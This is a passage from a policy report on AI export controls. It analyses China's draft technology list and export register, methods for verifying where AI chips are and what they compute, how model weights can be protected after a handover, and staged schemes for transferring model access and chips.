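Washington treated online access to a model as an export in the June letter, but China's commerce ministry says it is not one, even if the model is on the restricted list. The ministry's position appears in ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a set of official answers to questions about the draft.

| How a restricted Chinese model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
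|---|---|
| Through an API, app or website | Not an export of model technology |
| As a lightweight version on a user's device | Not an export of model technology |
| Installed on the developer's own cloud abroad | Export, but may qualify for automatic licensing |
| Installed on a customer's servers abroad | Export that needs a licence |
| Published for the first time | Export, but eligible for automatic licensing |
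| Already public | Outside the controls |

China's distinction mostly depends on whether the developer keeps custody of the model. A developer keeps custody when it runs the model for foreign customers through an API, a connection that lets their software send requests to the model, and gives it up when it installs the model on their servers. The exception for users' devices is harder to justify on these grounds, since even a lightweight model's weights must be stored on the device. The ministry may consider such versions too weak to matter.

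Washington was worried about a kind of misuse that a custody test does not cover, because a user can persuade a model to plan a cyberattack without having its weights. A good control on access would examine what users ask for, and the developer is better placed to do that than an export official.

The controls are lenient towards open release, even though it ends the developer's control over who has the model. Technology that is already public is exempt. New open releases of restricted models would qualify for automatic licences, which the ministry says it would approve almost as soon as a company files. China would therefore know about a release in advance but would rarely prevent it. This fits its policy of supporting open AI, and Chinese companies have gained many foreign users by publishing weights. But it also makes the rule stricter for a sale to one identified customer than for a release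 to unknown recipients.

### What exporters must register

Registration began on 16 October and lasts until the revised list takes effect. Exporters must register transfers of ownership to foreigners, licences for foreign use and cases in which a foreign party takes control of the technology's owner. They must also register exports that had begun but were not complete, which closes a common loophole in new rules. The ministry can add other cases by notice. According to ChinaTalk, no earlier revision of the list came with an interim register.

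The third case resembles Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore. Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the new system, they would learn of a similar sale before it happened.

Each entry in the register lists the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology, its purpose and its expected price. No American rule on model weights now requires comparable information. But exporters must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, and a company that wants to hide a transfer can leave it unregistered. The register also records the first foreign recipient and the stated purpose, but there appears to be no way to check what happens afterwards. Inspectors could later use it as a starting point, much like a baseline declaration, but it does not close the monitoring gap.

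Even honest exporters face some uncertainty. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), published on 20 November, notes that it was still unsettled which activities companies must register. It is unclear, for example, whether they must register a new open release. Publication is not one of the named cases, but ChinaTalk points out that the form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which could cover open releases. The automatic licences are still only a proposal, so companies must register now without being able to rely on them.

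Comments closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final list by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still describes the changes as proposals, though the firm may have written it earlier. The interim register has no fixed end date, so the ministries are under little pressure to issue the final list quickly.

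### A switch that someone else controls

The June letter took effect much faster than any ordinary rule. No developer could rush out a model ahead of it, and foreign users lost access to Fable before they had used it for long. Those would be strong advantages if a model gave dangerous help, and a month of public comment would then be far too long. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

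But foreign customers also learned how quickly they could lose access for reasons that had nothing to do with them. President Macron of France complained about a switch that can be turned off. This is a real difficulty for anyone who would rather give customers access to a model than give them its weights, because access is safer to grant when it can be cut off. If customers expect governments to cut it off without warning, they have a reason to prefer weights they can keep, such as those of Chinese open models. Some would then move from a service that its developer can monitor to a copy that nobody can. It is too early to say how many have done so, but a government that wants to keep foreign users on monitored services should cut off access rarely and explain why when it does.

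China's approach does less damage to trust in this respect, because it gave companies a draft to read and does not apply to ordinary online services. But it would be of little use in an emergency, because an official who saw a worrying entry in the register would need some other power to stop the export, at least until the licensing rules take effect.

### Releasing before the rule is final

A public draft gives companies time to act before it becomes law. ChinaTalk observes that China's controls exclude technology that is already public, which gives companies an incentive to publish models above the thresholds before the list is final. The Straits Times reported that Alibaba said in September it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Other Chinese developers may cross 2 trillion with their next releases.

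A company that intends to publish anyway benefits only modestly from rushing if automatic licences work as promised. The benefit is larger if the company doubts that promise, since an official who receives an application can always find a reason to delay it. Publishing before the deadline permanently removes that risk. A company selling weights privately has an incentive to finish the deal before it needs a licence. The register at least lets the ministry see such deals, including those already under way in October.

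There is no clear evidence yet that any developer has rushed a release. Such evidence would be hard to find, because Chinese developers already release models every few months to keep up with competitors, and a company that brought a release forward would be unlikely to say so. The American evidence is also inconclusive. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched models during the 60 days the June order allowed for designing a review, but Anthropic had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US and British governments, and OpenAI slowed its launch when asked.

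The ministries could remove most of companies' incentive to publish quickly during the comment period by excluding from the controls only technology that was already public on 16 October, the day they announced the draft.

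## Technical tests of monitoring for chips and weights

The export rules of 2026 rely heavily on what companies report about their own chips and customers. Technical checks could test some of those reports, but few are ready. Inspectors may soon be able to tell roughly where many newer chips are, but they can't yet reliably tell what the chips are computing. The hardware that could protect model weights after a handover may not withstand attacks by a government that possesses it.

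### Measuring where a chip is

The leading method uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. An inspector runs a *landmark server*, a trusted computer in a known place, which sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into it and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and because the number is new, nobody can have prepared the reply in advance. The server measures the time for the whole round trip, which limits how far away the chip can be:

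maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,500 km of the server. In optical fibre, light travels about 200 km per millisecond, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. The vacuum figure is safer because some radio links are faster than fibre. Either limit would be enough to show that a chip responding to a server near Singapore is not in China, since the closest undisputed Chinese territory, the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 km away. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to reply in under a millisecond.

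*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains that delays can make a chip look further away than it is, but never closer. The usual error is therefore failing to clear a compliant chip on a slow network. *AI Compute Governance*, a forum post, notes that congestion changes from moment to moment, so a fixed allowance for it causes false alarms. Inspectors can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply. They can also test from several landmark servers and find where the resulting distance limits overlap, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes.

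Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that compared methods of verifying where chips are. CSET required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only timing checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. Video inspections, inspections by mail, inventory software and satellite positioning were not secure enough. Satellite signals are also too weak to get through data centre walls, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

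### Tests of location checks

Researchers have demonstrated the timing method on Nvidia's H100. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls the prototype rudimentary. Transformer reports that the prototype's landmark servers ran on Google's ordinary cloud service. The demonstration is good evidence that the method can work with chips already in use, but a chip whose owner cooperates is a much easier test than one whose owner wants to hide it.

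*Unprivileged Topology Certificates* used 167 public landmark servers to place a rented V100, an older Nvidia chip, within 270 km of its declared site, and rejected all 11 decoys. It placed a newer B200 within 44 km, largely because more landmark servers were nearby. CSET puts the best achievable accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That accuracy is enough to identify the country in most cases, but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart.

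The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that if someone extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel instead propose recognising each chip by small physical differences in its hardware. Their prototype recognised up to 100% of chips in small tests. Real use would be harder, because an error rate of 0.1% would misidentify 5,900 of the 5.9 million AI chips that Nvidia may make this year.

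Transformer reports that smugglers typically divert chips in transit, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that timing checks offer limited visibility during shipping and storage, before the chips are installed. The checks can't distinguish a smuggled chip that never connects to the internet from one in a warehouse, because neither responds. A missing response can still be a useful lead if an inspector knows that the chip should be running by then. IAPS therefore suggests using timing checks first and following up anomalies with video or site inspections.

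### Nvidia's software

Nvidia has developed its own version of the timing method. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described it as optional, customer-installed software that estimates a chip's location from delays in communicating with Nvidia's servers. In December 2025 the company announced the product, Fleet Intelligence, mainly as a way for data centres to monitor their chips' health and performance. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling.

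Nvidia was apparently more confident in private. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called compulsory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him that of course they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions. As a sponsor of the bill, Foster is not a neutral witness, but what Nvidia did next fits his account.

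On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require *neoclouds* outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. Neoclouds are companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The tool is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Voltgrid News reports that operators can use it to prove the location of their chips in government audits, and that it covers more than 100,000 chips. But 100,000 is less than 2% of the chips Nvidia may make in 2026. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to operators that refuse.

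Fleet Intelligence relies on signed reports, which Nvidia supports only for its two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100 demonstration suggests Nvidia could extend this support to some older chips. Unless it does, the requirement will do little about the hundreds of thousands of older chips that smugglers have probably already moved.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some kind of location check compulsory, but not necessarily a timing check. A House committee passed a version in March 2026, which Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025),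 listed the main options:

- periodic audits on site
- certification by an American company that it still controls the chips
- timing checks
- other mechanisms that the department approves

Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

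Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced. Advance notice is a bigger weakness for chips than it was for reactors. The IAEA gave a week's notice before its early inspections, which was too little time to move a reactor but would be enough to truck away a few racks of chips.

If the act became law this month, companies might be able to export chips without the new checks until December 2027. The quoted text also seems to leave out chips already installed abroad, at least until someone transfers them.

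Lawmakers have agreed to attach the act and two other chip bills to the annual defence package. Eastland notes that Congress has passed that package every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law.

### Checks on what chips are doing

Because a chip's location does not show who is using it, inspectors also need evidence about the work itself.

Two surveys, one by Scher and Thiergart (first published in November 2024) and one by Baker and colleagues (2025), estimate how close possible checks are to being usable. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for international limits on AI. Both surveys assume that a government may be trying to cheat, which is harder to detect than a company's carelessness.

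| Check | Baker and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation and logging on the chip | Basic features are common; severe security problems remain | Minimal versions likely soon; current chips may not withstand a state |
| Devices monitoring links between chips | Suitable devices and analysis still needed | One type could take less than two years to design and test |
| Re-running declared work | Needs better protection against faked records | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
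| Measuring power | Sensors and models of normal use still needed | Difficult, but easier with temporary access to code |
| Inspections and interviews | Interviews are possible now, but their effectiveness is unclear | Inspections could start immediately if inspectors had access |

**Attestation** is the most developed of the technical checks. When a machine starts, its hardware calculates and signs a short fingerprint of the software it is loading. An inspector compares the fingerprint with that of approved software. Cloud companies already offer attestation commercially, and CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of CC* evaluates it on Google's cloud with Intel processors and H100s.

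A valid signature is good evidence that a machine loaded the approved software, but not of what the user did with it, since the same program can train a medical model or a military one. Software could log every job for inspectors, but Baker and colleagues consider reliably identifying disguised work an open problem. The inspector also has to trust the chip's designer. China, for example, would be unlikely to accept an American chip's signature as proof that an American company was keeping an agreement.

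Network taps, which are monitoring devices on the links between chips, would avoid some of that problem because both sides could examine them before installation. A tap would copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. Baker and colleagues think operators could add some versions to existing data centres. No one has yet worked out how to analyse the data well enough to rule out undeclared work.

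A simpler device would only limit how much data can pass. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. If each group could send one megabyte a second, it could send about 250,000 tokens of text a second at four bytes per token, or nearly 2,000 per chip. But groups training a trillion-weight model together might need to exchange two bytes per weight, or 2 terabytes, every few seconds. At one megabyte a second, each exchange would take 23 days.

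A single group of 128 H100s could still train a smaller model by itself, but at 40% utilisation it would need about 62 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The limit is well suited to preventing the largest training runs while allowing a data centre to answer users' queries. It is less useful if developers find ways to train with little communication, and Scher and Thiergart list progress on such methods among the main difficulties for verification.

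**Re-running declared work** is closer to a financial audit. The operator declares each job and saves intermediate results, and an inspector repeats a random selection to see whether the results match. If a fraction f of the saved segments is false, and an inspector checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of segments are false, checking 59 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% are false, the inspector needs to check 299 for the same chance. This assumes that repeating a false segment always exposes it. In practice, the same calculation can give slightly different results on different runs, and an operator might design records to pass the test. The inspector would also need the operator's code and data, so Scher and Thiergart propose doing the work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak them, though they call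 that a "tall order".

Sampling can only test jobs that the operator has declared. To look for others, inspectors could draw up a balance of chip-hours, much as the IAEA team did with uranium in South Africa:

unexplained chip-hours = (chips × hours available) − chip-hours of verified work

A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors could account for 95% of them, about 1.1 million would remain unexplained. At 40% utilisation, those hours would allow 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is far below 10²⁶ but enough to train a small model or improve an existing one.

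Power measurements could help inspectors account for chip use by showing when chips were idle. Baker and colleagues suggest placing sensors inside the data centre and comparing the readings with the power the declared work should have used. But inspectors would first need a good model of how much power each kind of work takes. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone could reliably separate training from other work if a government were trying to disguise the training.

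**Site inspections** require less new technology. Inspectors can count chips, check that nobody removes them and install cameras. Satellite images can help by revealing large buildings and cooling equipment, but they can't show what the chips inside are doing. The main obstacle is getting the host country's permission, so inspections could begin well before the technical checks are ready.

### Traces in published weights

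Investigators can sometimes learn what hardware a company used to train a model even if nobody monitored it at the time. Before training, software sets the model's weights to pseudo-random starting values. On Nvidia chips, the pattern of these values depends on how many processing units share the work: 132 on the generation that includes the H100, and 148 or 152 on the newer Blackwell chips. Some weights change so little in training that traces of the pattern survive.

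In November 2026 the researcher Will Depue used these traces to identify the chips behind several Chinese open-weight models. Fakti.bg's *AI's “DNA” reveals China's secrets* reports that Depue exactly reproduced 445 complete rows of one DeepSeek model's starting values on a Blackwell B300. An H100 did not produce the same values. The method also correctly identified the chips for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. Six models from four Chinese companies matched Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow companies to export to China.

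This is the closest thing in AI to the americium that inspectors used to tell when North Korea had separated plutonium. It is strong evidence about the type of chip that created the starting values, but Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* notes that it does not reveal where the chips were or how the companies got access to them. The companies may have rented the chips abroad. It also works only on models whose weights investigators can examine, so it can't help with a secret military model.

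### Protecting weights after a handover

Encryption protects weights in storage or on the way to a customer, because someone who steals the file without the key can't use it. But the customer's chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model. If the customer holds the key, encryption gives the developer no control over what the customer does with the decrypted weights.

*Trusted execution environments* are protected areas of a chip that even the chip's owner should not be able to read. They are meant to let a customer run a model without being able to copy it. The developer delivers encrypted weights, and the customer's machine attests that it is genuine and running software that both sides have approved. The developer's server sends the decryption key directly to the protected area only after this attestation. The approved software could also record use, or require a new key every month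 so that the developer could end access.

That would give developers much more control than they have now over models on customers' hardware. It would work less well on a classified network such as the one at Los Alamos, because the customer would have to run the key server inside the network and the developer would have no direct way to see the records.

Scher and Thiergart discussed protected hardware mainly as a way for one country to test another's model without seeing its weights. Attestation could also establish that the model being tested is the one in general use. They expected simple versions to be available soon, but warned that existing chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. A company renting a few machines may have no realistic way to extract the weights, but a government with its own laboratories has much more time and expertise, and it keeps the chips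 permanently.

The alternative is to keep the weights in one closely monitored data centre and let only the model's answers leave. Limiting the rate of outgoing data slows any attempt to copy the weights out. At one megabyte a second, a one-terabyte file would take nearly 12 days to leave, giving guards time to notice, but a 10-gigabyte model would take less than three hours. Guards would also have to stop people from carrying drives out.

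The same limit does almost nothing to prevent imitation. Anthropic says three Chinese companies copied Claude through 16 million exchanges. If each answer contained 1,000 tokens, the answers would total about 64 gigabytes and could leave the data centre in 18 hours under the limit. A data centre that can answer customers at a useful speed can also supply enough answers to train a competing model, so the developer would still have to detect copying from the accounts and questions, as it does now.

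Developers have to install all of these measures before the transfer, but some chips can still receive a new location check afterward through a software update.

### Costs and objections

Cost is a weak objection to timing checks. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier IAPS paper, estimated that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Another IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, is $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each. Using existing cloud servers, as the H100 demonstration did, might explain much of the difference. Even the highest figure is small compared with the value of the smuggling that prosecutors allege in a single case.

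CSET also simulated more than 10 million combinations of assumptions about cost and detection. In every one, timing checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. This result depends on the range of assumptions, and nobody has measured how often a determined smuggler could defeat either method. CSET warns that timing checks have serious limitations and recommends supplementing them with physical inspections.

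Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale. Supporters reply that location checks don't have to be perfect. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that the checks would help officials decide where to send a limited number of investigators. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* accepts that software is easier to spoof than specially designed hardware, but notes that a smuggler supplying a large data centre would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. This is a good argument for using timing checks to find suspicious cases, but not for treating a successful check as proof that a chip is in the right place.

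Security is a more serious concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the bill to the Clipper chip, a failed 1990s US plan for encrypted phones that the government could unlock. In August 2025, Nvidia similarly argued that its chips should have no "kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025).

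The comparison doesn't fit a timing check very well, because the chip only has to sign a number with a key it already has and does not reveal the data it is processing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* adds that nobody may interpret the bill as requiring a mechanism that impairs a chip, such as a kill switch. New software can still contain faults, especially if a law makes companies install it in a hurry, so it would be worth requiring outside security tests before the software becomes compulsory.

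Checks on how chips are used raise greater privacy concerns than location checks. A location accurate to 32 km reveals little about a customer's business, but a log of jobs may reveal the customer's products, methods and data. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, which gives the views of the technology trade group ITI, objects to the mention of "workload verification methods" in a version of the bill. Baker and colleagues recommend limiting such checks to large-scale computing and keeping the data confidential during analysis. These measures could reduce the problem considerably, but they depend on some of the same technology that is still missing.

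Foreign buyers may also fear that monitoring will turn into remote control. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, and American companies worry that customers will switch to Huawei, though for now Huawei makes too few chips to replace Nvidia in most markets. The buyers' fear is reasonable. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill next year under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). A foreign customer who accepts a location check today has no guarantee that Washington won't later use the same software to turn the chip off. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would be much more useful to buyers outside the United States if one of those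 parties were their own government.

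## Proposals for safeguards that tighten in stages

Few of the technical checks on chips and weights are ready, but a supplier can begin some transfers before all of them are. It can start with forms of access that it can already monitor and withdraw, then grant each further degree of custody only once a stated check is working, leaving the least reversible transfer until last. The monitoring gap is L = M − T, where T is the date of a transfer and M is the date on which the supplier can effectively monitor it. If the supplier sets T no earlier than M for each transfer, there is no gap, provided the check works.

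*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises three of the versions of this idea that researchers have proposed for AI models. Solaiman describes release as a gradient, from fully closed models through hosted access to downloadable weights and full openness. Under Shevlane's "structured access", the developer offers a model through an interface where it can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. Seger and colleagues recommend against unrestricted release of the most capable models and suggest staged release instead.

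In all three schemes, the developer decides who gets access to what. *MAIAM* would instead have regulators run the tiers, and would sort users by whether their purpose is learning, exploration or frontier work. Regulators are a sensible choice because a developer earns money by granting more access. But users can easily misstate their purpose, so someone would still have to monitor what they do.

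### Five steps for model weights

The ladder below combines parts of these schemes with published security standards and export rules. No government has adopted it as a whole.

| Step | Entry condition | What the developer can observe | What it can recall | What triggers a return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Safeguards have passed outside tests | Questions, answers and accounts | Future access | A serious bypass or signs of copying |
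| Vetted partners | Partner's identity and purpose check out | The same, for named organisations | The partner's access | Use outside the agreed purpose |
| Sealed hardware at the recipient's site, with keys elsewhere | Outside experts with the hardware in hand have failed to extract the weights | Software identity, key requests and perhaps usage records | Use of the model, by withholding the next key | Failed attestation, a broken seal or a refused inspection |
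| Full recipient custody | Recipient's security suits the model, and it accepts inspection | What the recipient reports and inspectors find | Future models and support | A failed inspection or suspected leak |
| Publication | Tests show little added danger, even with the safeguards removed | Downloads and public reports | Nothing | No return is possible |

Hosted services are routine, and the restricted launches of mid-2026 were examples of vetted access. The US government was to approve users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 customer by customer, according to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026), which cites The Guardian. More than 100 American institutions were on the list for Anthropic's Mythos, according to thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #5*. Without published entry conditions, an organisation excluded from either launch could not know how to qualify.

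The Centre for Future Generations proposes two kinds of access for researchers: a sandbox, where they can experiment with a model without handling its weights, and a verified download for people with suitable credentials, following the example of medical databases such as UK Biobank. These belong at different stages because the developer can close a sandbox, but a researcher who has downloaded a model has full custody of it.

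Sealed hardware would let a recipient keep its data on its own premises but prevent it from copying the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes one version, called hardware locking, in which a model runs only on specific, certified machines. It finds that how useful hardware locking would be for staged deployment is still unclear, and that the specialised hardware may cost too much for smaller developers.

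The same work describes an alternative based on homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to process data without decrypting it. The developer would release an encrypted model and keep the only means of encrypting inputs for it. A recipient could run the model only if the developer encrypted each input, so the developer could stop its use at any time. However, homomorphic encryption is normally far slower than computing on unencrypted data.

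Other researchers want to change the weights themselves. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) examines methods that transform a model so that people can run it locally without seeing the original weights, and proposes formal definitions of what such methods must prevent, including recovery of those weights. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes a single published model with public and restricted abilities. The software unlocks the restricted abilities by rearranging the weights according to a short key.

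This approach could combine two stages of access in one file, with one part open to the public and the rest limited to vetted users. But a leaked key would be as hard to recall as a leaked model, and the file it unlocks would already be public. The researchers have built only small versions, with up to 650 million weights, and a trillion-weight model is about 1,500 times larger.

### Security levels for whoever holds the weights

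Before granting full custody, a supplier needs a standard for the recipient's security. The most widely used terms come from the American research organisation RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels by the attackers that a system at each level should probably stop. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attacker | Examples of added measures |
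|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights stored only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Restricted interfaces to the weights; insider threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Protected chip memory; hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated network; eight independent layers of security |

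The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A claim that a data centre meets SL4 is therefore an informed judgement, and nobody can be sure the data centre would survive a real attack. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve.

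A task force of security specialists is now trying to make Security Level 5 (SL5) achievable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft covering the measures that take longest to prepare. It assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The goal is that by 2028 or 2029 developers could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, from the Washington think tank IFP, proposes a national programme with the same aim.

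Thiergart and colleagues note in their draft that the makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats their protections are meant to stop. Physical attacks are the kind a recipient government would be best placed to make. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory protection also depends on a separate processor in the same machine. Current chips therefore do not meet the entry condition for sealed hardware if the recipient is a capable state.

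RAND's levels have a related limitation, because they mostly describe a holder protecting weights from a foreign thief. RAND warns that this is significantly harder in countries where intelligence services use state power against organisations within their borders. Even a recipient that met SL4 against every outsider could still copy the model. Full custody therefore requires both high security and a recipient that the supplier can trust or inspect.

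The number of recipients matters too. If each of n holders has a chance p of losing its copy to a thief in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one copy leaks is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each holder carries a 2% risk, 20 holders carry a combined risk of 33%. A supplier that checks each applicant separately can have good reasons for every approval and still end up with more risk than it would have accepted at the start, so it should also limit the total risk.

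Staged safeguards could start from developers' own commitments. RAND observed in 2024 that several developers had published voluntary policies tying security to what a model can do, but that these did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes some measures in practice. Staff get access to weights only while they need it, and a dedicated team watches for unusual use. Such policies apply only to the developer, so a contract would have to extend them to a recipient.

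The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 tried to bind recipients. Under BIS (2025), approved data centre companies could store the weights of covered models abroad only in certain facilities, which had to meet security conditions that included FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud services. RAND lists that standard as one of many SL4 measures. The rule came close to requiring security before storage, but it appears to have let approved companies store weights in a facility that did not yet meet the conditions, provided it met them by 15 January 2026. A company that failed to comply could lose its approval, which would stop further exports but would not bring back any weights.

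The United States has nothing equally specific. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes draft guidance on AI data centres from the US standards agency, NIST. The guidance is voluntary, and it leaves buildings, supply chains and personnel to a related initiative. Those are some of the main routes a thief or disloyal employee would use to reach the weights. Wiley Rein points out that earlier NIST guidance often became compulsory through government contracts, and this could too.

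None of these standards fully covers know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to the methods developers use to improve models and identifies 44 ways to obtain them. A person can pass on some of these methods in a brief conversation. A supplier that sends engineers to install a model should decide in advance what they may teach, because teaching, like publication, cannot be undone.

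### Steps for chips and computing power

For chips, safeguards would most naturally tighten in stages as the quantity transferred increases. The US government considered such a scheme in early 2026, in a draft that Alper and Nellis of Reuters described on 5 March.

| Size of installation | Condition in the draft |
|---|---|
| Under 1,000 chips | Possible exemption if the exporter monitors the chips and software stops the recipient from linking them into larger clusters |
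| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the recipient's government |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by US export officials |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in US AI data centres, or security guarantees |

Capital Brief, relaying a Bloomberg report, describes the tiers slightly differently. In its version, the tiers are measured in Nvidia GB300 chips, any company building a cluster of more than 1,000 chips could face site visits, and the host government would be involved only above 200,000.

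The lower tiers made sense for monitoring. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s would need about eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so preventing recipients from linking small batches would rule out the largest training runs. The top tier was less coherent, because a foreign government's investment in American data centres doesn't show how it uses chips at home. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, told Reuters that the rule could help against smuggling, but that its worldwide scope raised concerns that the administration was more interested in leverage over allies than in security.

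The Commerce Department sent the draft to other agencies in late February and withdrew it on 13 March without giving a reason, as Freifeld reported in *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (2026). A former official thought the withdrawal reflected disagreements within the administration. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026), a current official said any discussions of the proposal had been preliminary. The November 2026 rule is based mainly on who will use the chips, so the United States still has no general rule with requirements that tighten in stages as the quantity of chips increases.

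The 2025 rule came closer to staged delivery. It limited how much computing power an approved company could have in each country, starting at 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in the first quarter of 2025 and rising to 5.064 billion (about 320,000 H100s) in 2027. The company had to report its inventory twice a year, keep records for five years and allow on-site reviews. BIS also asked applicants how they would verify that chips had stayed in the country, for example with timing checks.

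However, the limits rose with the calendar and not with the results of inspections. A stricter version would make each delivery depend on what inspectors had already found:

next delivery ≤ E − (D − V)

Here D is the number of chips delivered, V is the number inspectors have verified, and E is the largest number the supplier will allow to be unverified at any time. If E is 5,000 and inspectors can account for only 4,700 of the first 5,000 chips, the next delivery can contain at most 4,700. The supplier should probably deliver none, though, until someone explains the missing 300.

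Instalments also preserve the supplier's leverage, which Canada and Norway lost by delivering durable goods early. However, an honest buyer waits longer for a complete cluster. This is a serious drawback because chips become outdated within a few years, so the supplier should commit to inspection dates as well as delivery dates.

Conditions for data centres in the Gulf have so far relied more on negotiation. Alper and Nellis report that Saudi Arabia had to give the US government assurances before buying advanced chips, and that both Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates agreed to invest in the United States. The Commerce Department said in March that it wanted to formalise this approach. Government assurances are useful if they include inspection rights. Without those rights, they resemble India's promise to use the CIRUS reactor peacefully, and investment does not make up for the lack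 of inspection.

The United States is also promoting complete packages of American AI technology. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department invited proposals for such packages on 16 March, three days after withdrawing the draft rule. Buying chips, models and security systems together could make monitoring easier, because fewer companies would be responsible for it. The buyer would also become more dependent on those companies.

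### One request on both ladders

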